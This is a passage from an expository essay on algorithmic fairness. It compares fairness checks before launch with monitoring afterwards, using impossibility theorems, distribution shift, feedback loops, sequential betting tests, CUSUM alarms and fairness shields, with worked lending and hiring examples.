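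The best reply to the contestability argument is that revision can make things worse. Selbst and colleagues describe how a town might adopt a risk tool to release more people, and a new local government could then use it to keep them in jail. An employer free to change its metric at any time could also pick whichever one it currently passes. Rejected applicants benefit from a standard that stays the same long enough for them to hold the employer to it. This is a good reason to publish the metric, fix it for a stated period but not permanently, and say who may change it and how. Selbst and colleagues suggest keeping the value judgements behind a tool visible, so that later engineers can rework it when norms shift.

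Green's argument also supports monitoring less than it may appear to, because most of the decisions that Green wants to democratise come before launch. Only the premise that standards change implies that the public should keep having a say after launch.

### Harm before detection

The simplest objection to relying on monitoring is that it comes too late for some people. In the earlier hiring example, eight more of Group B's suitable applicants would have got interviews if the group had had Group A's true positive rate. If the employer runs a round like this every month and checks its figures every quarter, 24 suitable people will have lost an interview before the first check.

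Some harms are also hard to reverse. Green cites research showing that detention before trial makes conviction more likely and reduces later employment. Others take a long time to show up in the data. Fazelpour and colleagues note that a lender may wait decades to find out whether a borrower defaults, so a monitor that needs true outcomes may produce no results for much of a system's life.

One reply is that medicine accepts a similar tradeoff. Doctors run clinical trials knowing that some participants may be worse off, because the results help them treat later patients better. Fazelpour and colleagues use this comparison to argue that the moral value of an action includes what people learn from it. The comparison is weaker here because trial participants normally consent and trials often have rules for stopping early, whereas a job applicant may not know that a model scored the application.

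A better reply is that waiting also harms people if the existing process is worse. Kleinberg and colleagues cite an analysis of bail decisions in New York, which found that an algorithm could in principle allow the city to jail 42% fewer people with no increase in crime. The largest benefits would go to black and Hispanic people, who made up nine in ten of those in jail. But Green reports that risk tools in use have not produced the expected increase in releases, largely because judges responded to them in punitive and racially biased ways.

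Green suggests running experiments before deployment on how people use a tool's advice. These would catch some of the harm that testing the model alone misses, without putting anyone's liberty at risk. The objection is therefore a strong reason to do as much checking as possible before launch, but not a reason to stop checking afterwards, because harm lasts longer when nobody looks for it.

### Monitoring as a licence to launch

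A promise to monitor can also serve as an excuse for launching a weak system. Launching brings in revenue or savings immediately, while the promise costs almost nothing at first. Once staff depend on the system, withdrawing it is expensive. If regulators or managers accept the promise in place of good results before launch, weak systems will be launched and stay in use.

Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) similarly argue in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that an audit that begins after an institution has chosen its objective can give an unequal policy the authority of a technical approval, even if the auditors are honest. The Dutch tender shows how little a promise to monitor might require. It stated that standardised data would improve the quality of matches but named no metric or threshold, so anyone monitoring the finished system would have had no agreed standard to compare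 it with.

But design work can provide the same excuse. Selbst and colleagues warn of "rhetorical closure", in which developers regard a system as fair because it includes a mathematical definition of fairness, and everyone stops examining the issue. An organisation could easily use a vendor's certificate that bias has been removed from a model to justify a launch, just as it could use a monitoring plan. These are all arguments about incentives, and none of these authors measured how often organisations behave this way.

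A promise to monitor means little without agreement before launch on the metric, the value that triggers action, and who can switch the system off. Ragnedda and Ruiu add that contracts should say whether an institution can drop a system without losing essential data or services. Without such a term, an institution may be unable to use its authority to withdraw the system.

### Choosing the target, and whether to build

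The strongest argument for attending to fairness before launch is that this is when developers choose what to predict and whether to build a model at all. Equalising error rates doesn't correct a wrong target, such as the healthcare model's use of costs in place of need. Kleinberg and colleagues stress that algorithms are extremely sensitive to the choice of outcome.

Critics of design-time bias removal make this argument just as forcefully. Selbst and colleagues advise developers to work through the five traps in reverse, starting with whether any technical tool is appropriate. *Fairness Across Fields* (2026), which compares software engineering with the human sciences, reports calls for "ethical refusal", a willingness to leave some technologies unbuilt. Ragnedda and Ruiu want auditors to ask who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered and what would happen without automation.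 They also want affected communities to have standing to influence the objective before deployment. On this point, the critics disagree mostly with developers who start their fairness work only once they have a dataset and a target.

The best reply is that an organisation can make a choice before launch without knowing its consequences. Researchers identified the flaw in the healthcare target by studying an algorithm that American health systems were already using. An organisation can also reconsider whether to have the system, and Selbst and colleagues say that a failed implementation may be a good reason to shelve it. Still, people reading a monthly report won't be prompted to question the target unless the report's designers planned for that.

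### Are algorithms easier to inspect than people?

Kleinberg and colleagues start from the difficulty of proving discrimination. If an employer hires more men than women, a court has to find out why, and the managers responsible may lie or may not know their own reasons. With an algorithm, an investigator can change one feature of an application, run it again and see whether the decision changes, which nobody can do with a manager. The investigator can also examine which outcome the developers chose to predict and which data they used for training. The investigator can then trace a gap to the target, the inputs, a badly fitted scoring rule or differences that arose earlier, for instance because some applicants went to poorly funded schools.

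Bias can also be easier to correct. Suppose teachers write weaker recommendation letters for students of one race. A model can detect that these students later earn better grades than their letters would suggest, and adjust its predictions, but only if it has data on race. Antidiscrimination law often restricts this use of race.

The argument depends on investigators being able to run the algorithm, because reading the code isn't enough to find out what it will do. Kleinberg and colleagues want the law to require organisations to store every component, including the training data, and make it available for examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

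Even if the condition holds, the argument is a stronger case for algorithms over unaided human judgement than for design over monitoring. The stored data that help a court investigate a model also help an auditor check it every month. They can show each case where a recruiter overrode the score, but not why. The argument is also about models trained to predict one outcome from a known dataset. An employer that rents a general-purpose language model can change the name on a CV and run it again, but it usually can't see the training data, and nobody trained the model to predict who would do well at that company.

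### How far the critics go

Few of these authors think design work is futile. Selbst and colleagues say their argument doesn't make fair machine learning impossible. Fazelpour and colleagues think disparity metrics are useful for prompting an investigation, and object mainly to treating them as the goal. Green accepts formal methods where a gap doesn't reflect social hierarchy and the decision doesn't deepen one, but expects this to be uncommon in high-stakes decisions. Ferrara describes fairness in networks and rankings as emerging from interactions between people, but still proposes changes to the algorithms and governance over a system's whole life. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) notes that fairness has a dimension of time, and calls algorithmic fairness necessary but not sufficient for just AI.

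*Fairness Across Fields* comes closer to the strong claim. It argues that technical definitions of fairness don't produce systems free from discrimination, even within their own technical scope. Freedom from discrimination is a high standard. One of Kamiran and Calders's methods removed most, but not all, of the disparity in predictions from census data, so it was not futile by that measure.

Philosophers have raised more basic doubts. Atoosa Kasirzadeh argues in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022) that the field, as it currently defines its task, can't accommodate injustice that arises from social structures. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue in *Proceed with Caution* (2022) that where such injustice exists, relying on algorithms alone is procedurally unjust. Treating like cases alike requires knowing which cases are relevantly alike, and they think this takes human deliberation.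 If so, being able to inspect a model doesn't make relying on it fair. Monitoring wouldn't solve the problem either, unless the people reading the results could reconsider how the system compares people.

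## What mathematics shows about fairness after launch

A small example illustrates fairness drift. Suppose a lender approves every applicant who has been in the same job for two years and rejects everyone else. At launch, half the applicants in each of Groups A and B meet this condition, so the impact ratio is 1. Then a large employer that mostly hired from Group B closes, and the share of Group B applicants who meet the condition falls to 35%. The lender now approves 50% of Group A and 35% of Group B, so the impact ratio is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.7.

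The rule went from perfect demographic parity to well below the four-fifths threshold without any change to its code. It crossed the threshold when Group B's share fell below 40%.

It is harder to tell whether the rule has become unfair, because the impact ratio leaves out how many of these applicants would repay. Suppose that at launch half of each group would repay, and that 80% of the applicants who would repay have two years in a job, compared with 20% of those who would not. Two different changes could then lower Group B's approval rate to 35%.

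Under *label shift*, fewer people in Group B would repay, but the mix of work histories stays the same among those who would repay and among those who wouldn't. Under *covariate shift*, fewer people in Group B have two years in a job, but people with a given work history are as likely to repay as before.

| | Both groups at launch | Group B after label shift | Group B after covariate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
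| Would repay | 50% | 25% | 41% |
| Approved | 50% | 35% | 35% |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 68% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| Precision | 80% | 57% | 80% |
| Impact ratio | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

After the label shift, equalised odds still holds, but far more of the loans to Group B default. After the covariate shift, precision is still equal across groups, but a creditworthy applicant in Group B has a 68% chance of approval instead of 80%. A monthly table of approval rates would look the same in both cases.

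### Why some metric has to fail

In both columns at least one metric other than the impact ratio stopped being equal. This was unavoidable once the groups repaid at different rates. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the reason in one equation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the group's base rate, in this case the share of its members who would repay. PPV is the positive predictive value, another name for precision. FNR is the false negative rate, the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender rejects, and equals one minus the true positive rate. FPR is the false positive rate.

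The equation is a way of counting people. For example, a lender might have 1,000 applicants, with a base rate of 0.5, a false negative rate of 0.2 and a precision of 0.8. Of the 500 who would repay, the lender approves 400. Because precision is 0.8, those 400 are 80% of all approvals, so the lender also approves 100 of the 500 people who won't repay. The false positive rate is therefore 0.20.

If the base rate is instead 0.25, with the same precision and false negative rate, the lender approves 200 of the 250 applicants who would repay and 50 of the 750 who would not. The false positive rate is therefore 50 ÷ 750, or about 0.07. Approving another 100 applicants who would not repay would raise that rate to 0.20 but reduce precision to 57%, as in the label-shift column.

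If two groups have different base rates, they can't have the same precision, false negative rate and false positive rate, except in extreme cases such as a lender that never approves a bad risk. The calculation doesn't depend on how the lender makes decisions, so a better algorithm can't avoid this limit.

Chouldechova applied this to COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending that ProPublica criticised. In the Florida data, the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. With these rates, if precision and false negative rates were equal for both groups, the equation would give black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. ProPublica found a larger gap, nearly two to one. COMPAS also had a lower false negative rate for black defendants, which raises their false positive rate further.

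Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that output probabilities. They consider three conditions. Scores should be calibrated in each group, so that 30% of the people given a 30% risk reoffend. The average score of people who reoffend should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of people who don't. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or both groups reoffend at the same rate.

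If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. If x is the average score of people who reoffend and y is the average score of people who don't, then p = p·x + (1 − p)·y. Unless prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0), only one value of p solves this equation for given values of x and y, so two groups with the same x and y must have the same base rate. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan also proved that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. Both results also apply to human judges.

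People usually cite these theorems to show that a developer must choose a metric. They also matter after launch, because base rates change. In the lending example, the base rates were equal at launch, so all the metrics agreed and choosing between them required no sacrifice. If Group B's base rate falls to 40%, keeping equalised odds means accepting a precision of 73% for that group, and at 25% the precision falls to 57%. An organisation that chose equalised odds before launch, for good, documented reasons, may have weighed a much smaller sacrifice than the one it now makes.

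Somerstep and colleagues (2024), cited in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), show that the effects of decisions on people can also remove the incompatibility between common fairness metrics. For example, a lending policy could help more people in the poorer group become likely to repay, until the two groups' base rates of repayment are equal.

### When the system produces its own data

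The change described so far came from outside the system, but a system can also distort the records that people use to estimate base rates. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) showed this with a model based on an urn of coloured balls.

A town has two areas, A and B, and one police officer. An urn holds a red ball for each crime on record in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every morning someone draws a ball at random, the officer patrols the area of that colour, and the ball goes back. If the officer finds a crime, a new ball of the same colour goes in as well. The officer is therefore more likely to patrol the area with more recorded crime, and new records come only from the area patrolled.

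Suppose first that crime is equally common in both areas. The urn's proportions still settle at a random value, rather than reliably approaching an even split. How likely each value is depends on the balls the urn started with. If it started with one of each colour, every split from 0% to 100% is equally likely.

Now suppose that a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to match crime, which would give B about 52% of them, but B's share tends to 100%. If half the balls in the urn are black, 52.4% of new balls will be black on average. If 90% are black, 90.8% of new ones will be. The black share of new balls is always a little higher on average than the share already in the urn, so B's share tends to keep rising.

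The model so far leaves out crimes that residents report, which enter the records no matter where the officer is. Including these reports reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With equal weight on reported and discovered crimes, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B 53.6% of patrols in this example, an error of just over one percentage point. The error grows when the areas differ more or when the system relies more on crimes that officers discover.

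"Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing" then simulated the process with data from Oakland, California. One area had 609 past incidents on record and another had 7, although estimates of drug use implied a much smaller difference, 3.69 incidents a day against 2.36. Based on those estimates, the first area should have received 61% of patrols. When the urn model was updated only with crimes that patrols discovered, it eventually sent every patrol to the first area.

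The proposed correction is to discard some of the records. If the police go to A on 90% of days and B on the other 10%, the system discards 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. The chance that a patrol visits and the system keeps a record is 0.9 × 0.1 times the crime rate in A, and 0.1 × 0.9 times the crime rate in B. Both products equal 0.09, so records accumulate in proportion to actual crime. In the simulations, the corrected urn settled at about the right split. With the same filter, PredPol, a commercial policing system, also fluctuated around the right split, without any changes to its software.

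This is a point in favour of design, because an engineer who understands a feedback loop before launch can build in a correction for it. But the correction assumes that officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues say it might not work otherwise. It also requires officers to make some visits to both areas. Similarly, a lender that never approves a certain kind of applicant has no records to reweight. Monitoring can fail too, because someone who checked the police model against discovered crimes would find plenty of crime in B, just as the model predicted.

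### When a fair decision changes the people it is about

A decision can also change the person it is about. For example, a borrower's credit score rises if they repay a loan and falls if they default. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) examines how a fairness constraint affects a disadvantaged group's average score after one round of lending.

In one lending simulation, a repaid loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150. A loan therefore raises the score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds. If the bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment. The bank would therefore refuse people whose chance of repayment is between two-thirds and 80%, even though a loan would raise their scores on average.

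In a hypothetical group of 100 loan applicants, 10 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance, 20 have a 60% chance and 50 have a 40% chance. The bank approves those most likely to repay first.

| Loans approved | Change in the group's average score |
|---|---|
| 10 (the bank's most profitable choice) | +5.25 |
| 30 | +9 |
| 50 | +6 |
| 60 | 0 |
| 70 | −6 |

More lending helps the group until it reaches 30 loans. After that, each extra loan does harm on average, and at 60 the harm has cancelled out the benefit. Liu and colleagues call this relationship the outcome curve, and prove that it has this shape whenever better scores go with better results from a loan.

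A fairness constraint moves the bank along the curve but doesn't specify how far. Under demographic parity, a small disadvantaged group has little effect on total profit, so the bank picks a shared approval rate close to the most profitable rate for the majority. If that rate is 30%, the disadvantaged group does much better than it would if the bank only maximized profit. At 60% the group's average score doesn't change, and at 70% it falls.

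Equal opportunity (equal true positive rates) can overshoot in the same way. It can also lead the bank to approve fewer people from the disadvantaged group than it would with no constraint, which may happen when inequality within that group is high. Liu and colleagues found that demographic parity can do harm in settings where equal opportunity helps, and vice versa.

They also ran the model on the 2003 US credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had used, comparing black and white borrowers. The effect of demographic parity depended on how much a default cost the bank relative to what a repaid loan earned. At a ratio of four to one, demographic parity lowered the average score of black borrowers, while equal opportunity did about as well as no constraint. At ten to one, neither constraint lowered their average score.

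The model's assumptions somewhat favor banks. It treats a refusal as harmless, so in the model a bank that lends to almost nobody in a group does that group no harm, although the gap between groups may grow. It also assumes at first that scores are accurate. If scores understate how well the disadvantaged group would repay, the bank lends that group too little, and Liu and colleagues show that fairness constraints then help in more cases.

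Valdrighi and colleagues recently found that a fairer policy can also end up better for the lender when each policy is judged on the population it produces. Their lender minimises a weighted sum of its own loss and a measure of unfairness, where a weight of 0 means ignoring fairness and 1 means ignoring profit. They used the same credit data and measured unfairness by the rejection rate of the worse-off group. For every weight below about 0.19, some fairer policy made the lender or the worse-off group better off without making either worse off. At a weight of 0.19, the cut-off for black applicants was about 580, compared with 655 under pure profit-seeking, while the cut-off for white applicants was unchanged.

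This didn't hold for a measure that counts only the gap between groups. The lender could then reduce unfairness by rejecting more white applicants, and it lost more by doing so than it gained from lending to black applicants. Its own loss after deployment was lowest at a weight of zero.

Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that rising accuracy after launch can be misleading. They tried an extreme case in which defaults lower scores and nothing raises them. Approving more black applicants made those applicants worse risks, and the lender's accuracy improved because it was now right to reject more of them. A dashboard tracking accuracy and the rejection rate for black applicants would have shown both improving.

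A designer who could predict these effects would not need a fairness constraint. Liu and colleagues suggest instead choosing the approval rate that most improves the disadvantaged group's scores, within a limit on lost profit. But this requires a good model of how loans affect borrowers. In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) point out that such models are rarely perfect, which they give as a reason for monitoring.

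### How much fairness a limited shift can destroy

The best mathematical reply from the design side is that a small change in the population can do only limited damage, and that a developer can work out the limit before launch. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, give a bound that, for two groups, has this form:

gap after the shift ≤ gap at launch + (L for Group A × B for Group A) + (L for Group B × B for Group B)

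The gap is the difference between groups that the chosen metric measures. B is the largest shift the developer thinks a group could undergo, and L is the most the gap can grow per unit of shift in that group.

For demographic parity under label shift, B is the change in the group's base rate, and L is the difference between its true and false positive rates. In the lending example, that difference is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Group B's base rate fell by 0.25 and Group A's didn't change, so the bound on the gap is 0 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. The actual gap was also 15 points (50% − 35%).

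Covariate shift needs a different measure. For each kind of applicant, the developer divides the new frequency by the old one, then takes the variance V of these ratios across the original applicants. If s is the group's approval rate at launch, the group adds at most √(s(1 − s) × V) to the gap. Group B's ratios are 0.7 (0.35 ÷ 0.5) for people with two years in a job and 1.3 (0.65 ÷ 0.5) for everyone else. V is therefore 0.09, and the limit is √(0.25 × 0.09), again 0.15.

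A developer can also use the bound to work out how much change the rule can tolerate. Suppose the lender wants the impact ratio to stay at 0.8 or above, which allows a gap of 10 points while Group A's approval rate is 50%. Dividing 0.10 by 0.6 gives about 0.17. Under label shift, the rule meets this target as long as Group B's base rate falls by no more than about 17 points and Group A's doesn't change. This limit is much more useful than a certificate that the rule was fair on launch day, and it gives the people monitoring the system a number to watch.

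The formulas imply that a more accurate model's demographic parity is more sensitive to label shift, because such a model has a larger difference between its true and false positive rates.

To use the bound, a developer has to know the gap at launch, the model's approval or error rates in each group, what kind of shift to expect, and the largest possible shift in each group. The last two are difficult to know. The specific formulas don't cover a mixture of label and covariate shift, which a recession could easily cause. The bound also doesn't account for the direction of the shifts. If both base rates might fall by 25 points, it allows for a gap of 30 points, although equal falls in the lending example would leave no gap.

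Chen and colleagues tested the formulas on about 1.6 million US census records. Their classifiers predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the groups were men and women. For models trained on 2014 data and used in the same state in 2018, the label-shift bound was higher than the actual change in the gap, as it should be, and of the same order of magnitude. For models moved from one state to another, the demographic parity bound was useful only for some cut-offs. In both tests the researchers measured the shift afterwards, but a developer in 2014 would have had to guess it.

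Another option is to train for stability from the start. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) proposes classifiers whose fairness guarantees hold for any mix of groups, even one not known in advance. This would help a lender that began getting more applicants from Group B, but it wouldn't obviously help in the lending example, where the change was within the group.

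Monitoring also requires assumptions about how a system can change. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025) show in *Algorithmic Fairness* that without such assumptions, no monitor can tell whether a system's outcomes will be fair in the long run.

### Possible, but how likely?

Most of these results show that an effect occurs under some conditions. Liu and colleagues, for instance, prove that a constraint does harm for some sizes of the disadvantaged group and helps for others. Their proofs don't establish which sizes are common among real lenders.

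The theorems also don't establish how quickly anything happens. The urn result for crime rates of 10% and 11%, for example, holds with probability 1, but only in the limit of infinitely many patrols. In that model, the number of records in A grows roughly as the number in B raised to the power 10/11. Starting from an even split, B's records would have to grow about 31-billion-fold before B received 90% of the patrols, which no police force will ever see. Ensign and colleagues' Oakland simulations used crime rates that were further apart and let old records fade, and the urn moved towards sending everyone to one area within 1,000 simulated days. Whether runaway feedback is a practical danger therefore depends on details that the theorem leaves out.

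The same is true of drift from outside. If the base rate among a lender's Group B applicants falls by two points over ten years, the label-shift formula gives a gap of about one point, which the lender could reasonably ignore. If the base rate falls by 20 points, the gap will be 12 points and the impact ratio will be below 0.8. The mathematics is the same in both cases, and finding out which is more common requires records of real applicants, kept for years.

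## How a running system is monitored for unfairness

A monitor is a program that takes in a system's decisions as they happen and keeps an up-to-date estimate of a fairness metric. An employer that wanted to monitor its hiring model would need to do six things:

1. Log each decision, with the date, the model's version and score, the cut-off in force and what the recruiter finally decided.
2. Record or estimate each applicant's group.
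3. Add the outcome when it arrives, if the metric depends on it.
4. Update the estimate.
5. Raise an alarm if the estimate crosses a limit that somebody set in advance.
6. Have a named person investigate, with the authority to correct the system, pause it or withdraw it.

Step 4 takes very little computing. The monitors in *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) updated their estimates in under a millisecond per observation. People who don't want to write their own monitors can use tools such as *FairMon* (2026), which lets users define a fairness metric in a graphical interface and plots it as decisions come in. The harder problems are deciding when a gap justifies an alarm and getting the data for steps 2 and 3.

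### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

An ordinary significance test at the 5% level, run once on a number of people fixed beforehand, wrongly flags a fair system 5% of the time. An employer that tests every month for two years runs 24 tests. If each test uses new applicants, a fair system has a 0.95²⁴, or 29%, chance of passing them all, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 71%.

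If the employer tests all the data collected so far each time, the tests overlap and false alarms build up more slowly, but a fair system will still eventually fail a test if the employer keeps testing.

The employer could make each test stricter than the last, for instance by halving the level each time, from 2.5% for the first test to 1.25% for the second and so on. The levels would never add up to more than 5%. But by the tenth month the level would be about 0.005%, so the monitor would miss all but very large gaps.

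### Betting against fairness

An anytime-valid test allows a check after every new observation without raising the overall false-alarm rate. Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, built one around an imaginary gambler who suspects that a system is unfair. She starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each pair of decisions, one from each group:

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + λ × difference)

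The difference is the decision for the Group A applicant minus the decision for the Group B applicant, counting an invitation as 1 and a rejection as 0. The stake, λ, is the share of her wealth she bets, and she must choose it before the decisions arrive. If λ is 0.2, her wealth grows by 20% when the employer invites only the Group A applicant, shrinks by 20% when it invites only the Group B applicant, and otherwise stays the same.

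If both groups have the same selection rate, gains and losses are equally likely and the auditor's wealth doesn't grow on average. If Group A has the higher rate, gains are more common and her wealth tends to grow exponentially. She starts with a wealth of 1 and rejects the claim of fairness when it reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable false-alarm rate. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 20.

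The false-alarm rate stays below α no matter how often the auditor checks. Suppose the system is fair and the gambler quits as soon as she has 20. If she reached 20 more than 5% of the time, her average final wealth would be more than 0.05 × 20 = 1. But in a fair game that never lets her go into debt, her average final wealth can't exceed her starting wealth of 1. The mathematician Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939.

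The gambler doesn't need to know in advance which group the system favours. Chugg and colleagues start λ at zero and adjust it after every pair based on the results so far. A negative λ is a bet that Group B does better. If one group has more applicants, she waits for someone from the smaller group and pairs the decision on that person with the average decision for the larger group's recent applicants. To test for equal opportunity instead of demographic parity, she bets only on suitable applicants.

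Chugg and colleagues tested the betting method on credit-default, census and health-insurance data, using models that violated equal opportunity. They compared it with a permutation test, which shuffles the group labels to see how often chance alone would produce so large a gap. Repeating the permutation test without a correction was occasionally faster, but only with a false-alarm rate above 50%. With the correction that halves the significance level each time, it was slower than the betting test. The betting test stayed within the chosen false-alarm rate and, for a given rate, almost always detected unfairness soonest.

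Another experiment used a fair model for 400 steps and then replaced it with an unfair one. The betting test kept its guarantee, but even the corrected permutation test now often had a false-alarm rate above 10%, because shuffling is valid only if the data don't change over time.

That guarantee applies to a system that is fair at every step. If a gap opens and later closes, the gambler may never reach her target, although she probably will if the gap lasts long enough. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), which applies related tests to loan-risk models, restarts its tests to detect changes. Restarting keeps the gambler's losses during a long fair period from delaying an alarm, but it also gives a fair system new chances to set off a false alarm.

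An employer may also want to ignore small gaps. The gambler then splits her money between two bets, one for each direction, and subtracts the tolerated gap from the difference each time. This makes detection slower, because the expected wait is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the amount by which the gap exceeds the tolerance. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, detecting a 10-point gap takes roughly four times as long as with no tolerance.

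### Adding up small excesses

Factories have long used another method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. The monitor adds up how far each period's gap exceeds a limit:

new score = old score + gap − limit − slack (or zero, if this is negative)

The slack absorbs small fluctuations, and resetting negative scores to zero prevents a few good months from hiding later bad ones. Narla used a limit of 10 percentage points, a slack of 1 and an alarm when the score passes 10. With invented monthly gaps, those settings work like this:

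| Month | Gap in selection rates | Gap minus 11 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 13 | +2 | 2 |
| 3 | 14 | +3 | 5 |
| 4 | 12 | +1 | 6 |
| 5 | 16 | +5 | 11 (alarm) |

Amazon's commercial monitor, SageMaker Clarify, evaluates each period separately. Narla presents CUSUM as a way to catch slow changes that such a monitor might miss because no single month looks dramatic. Narla tested CUSUM on a simulated shift, so the test shows only that the alarm works on the kind of drift it was designed for.

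Narla's settings would be a poor choice for a small employer. Suppose a fair system invites half of all applicants, and 40 people from each group apply every month. Chance alone would produce an average gap of about 9 points between the groups, in either direction. The score would often rise even though the system was fair.

In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) instead set the alarm threshold at a multiple of the normal variation in the system's own gap between groups. They simulated 16 disease-prediction tasks in each of three populations, for 48 runs in total, and then made the model miss more ill patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. The monitor examined patients in windows of 1,200 and compared this group with commercially insured patients.

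| Alarm threshold | Shifts detected, of 48 | Average delay when detected | Average windows between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 | about 1,800 patients | 10 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 | about 3,000 patients | 21 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 | about 3,400 patients | 52 |

On average, faster detection came with more false alarms, but the results differed widely between populations. At the middle setting, one population accounted for all 27 false alarms and another for seven of the eight missed shifts. The second had the noisiest normal period, so the monitor gave it the highest threshold and then missed real changes. A hospital that copied another hospital's alarm settings could easily get false alarms or miss real shifts in the same way. Roy and colleagues recommend no default setting, and say that operators should choose an acceptable false-alarm rate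 and calibrate the monitor on their own patients.

Finding the cause after an alarm can also go wrong. Roy and colleagues built a diagnostic to tell whether the cause is a model that relies on misleading proxies or bad labels. It was right in all 144 cases where they gave it the correct proxy columns. When they gave it unrelated columns, it identified none of the 48 model problems, and in 36 of them it reported no material disparity. The output did not indicate that it had examined the wrong columns.

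### What a monitor's estimate guarantees

A monitor can report an interval for the gap, such as 2 to 8 points, instead of only raising an alarm. Henzinger and colleagues distinguish two guarantees for such intervals. If a monitor is *pointwise sound*, the interval at any one time has, say, a 95% chance of containing the true value. If it is *uniformly sound*, there is a 95% chance that every interval it ever reports contains the true value. A pointwise sound monitor that runs forever will almost certainly be wrong at some point, for much the same reason that repeated tests raise false alarms.

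The stronger guarantee requires wider intervals. Cano and colleagues give formulas for a group whose selection rate is fixed but unknown. After 1,000 decisions, the margin is ±4.3 percentage points for a pointwise sound monitor and ±9.4 for a uniformly sound one. After 10,000 decisions, the margins are ±1.4 and ±3.1. An auditor who will look once, on a date set in advance, can use the narrower interval, but someone who watches all year and acts on the worst reading needs the wider one.

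What a monitor can estimate also depends on assumptions about how the system and its population change:

| Assumption | What a monitor can estimate |
|---|---|
| None | The gap in decisions already made |
| Each group's selection rate is fixed | Present and future rates |
| Rates move among a limited set of values, with fixed probabilities, and the monitor receives a label for the current one | Present rates, and rates over a stated future period |
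| The same, but without labels, and with a known limit on how long the process takes to settle | Long-run average rates |
| Each event changes the rates by a known amount | Present rates, and their average so far |

Without assumptions about the system, a monitor can only count past decisions. Suppose one lender will reject everyone in Group B forever, while another will reject the first million and then accept everyone. Their records for Group B are identical for the first million decisions. Since the change could come after any number of decisions, no number of rejections is enough to determine which kind of lender is being monitored. Cano and colleagues use this argument to prove their result about long-run fairness.

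A wrong assumption about how a system behaves can be worse than no assumption. In another of their examples, a rate occasionally switches between 90% and 10%. The long-run average is 50%, but if the rate stayed at 90% long enough, a monitor designed for a fixed rate would report something near 90% with high confidence.

The last row of the table covers the feedback in lending. In *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, Henzinger and colleagues tracked the gap between two groups' average credit scores as loans changed those scores. A repayment that adds one point to a borrower's score raises the average for a group of N people by 1/N. The monitor subtracts all such changes in the average from each new applicant's score, which makes every observation an estimate of the group's starting average. It then adds the changes back to get the current average.

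The monitor doesn't require knowledge of the bank's lending policy, so an outside watchdog could use it. But it does require knowing how much each repayment or default changes a score. If defaults lower scores more than assumed, the monitor's estimate will become steadily less accurate, and the reported margin of error won't widen to reflect this.

### Changing decisions as they happen

An organisation can let a program override decisions before they take effect, rather than wait for someone to respond to an alarm. Computer scientists call such a program an enforcer or a shield. Meta uses run-time correction for its housing ads under court supervision.

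Keeping a selection rate on target is easy if nothing else matters. Cano and colleagues describe an enforcer that accepts the next person whenever the rate so far is at or below the target, and otherwise rejects them. Applied to each group separately, it would keep the groups' rates almost equal but ignore everything else about the applicants. It is difficult to meet the target with few or minor changes to the system's decisions.

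*Fairness Shields* (2024) treats this as a planning problem. For each possible decision, the shield calculates the expected loss of utility from all the later overrides needed to finish the period within the permitted gap. It changes the system's decision only if the alternative has a lower expected loss. In tests on well-known datasets, shielded classifiers were fair in every run of a fixed length. With repeated periods, they were fair in most runs but could fail when one group had too few people in a period. The loss of utility was usually small, though it was larger when the permitted gap was narrower. It was smaller if the developer had already trained the classifier to be fair, so work before launch can reduce the loss from enforcement afterwards.

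Shields resemble the threshold adjustments that developers make before launch, and *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) classes its own version as a kind of post-processing. Unlike a threshold adjustment, which changes the system once, a shield keeps intervening as results come in. The shield still needs a known or learned distribution of future decisions and costs, as the thesis *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) explains. If the pool of applicants changes, the shield's plan may no longer minimize those costs.

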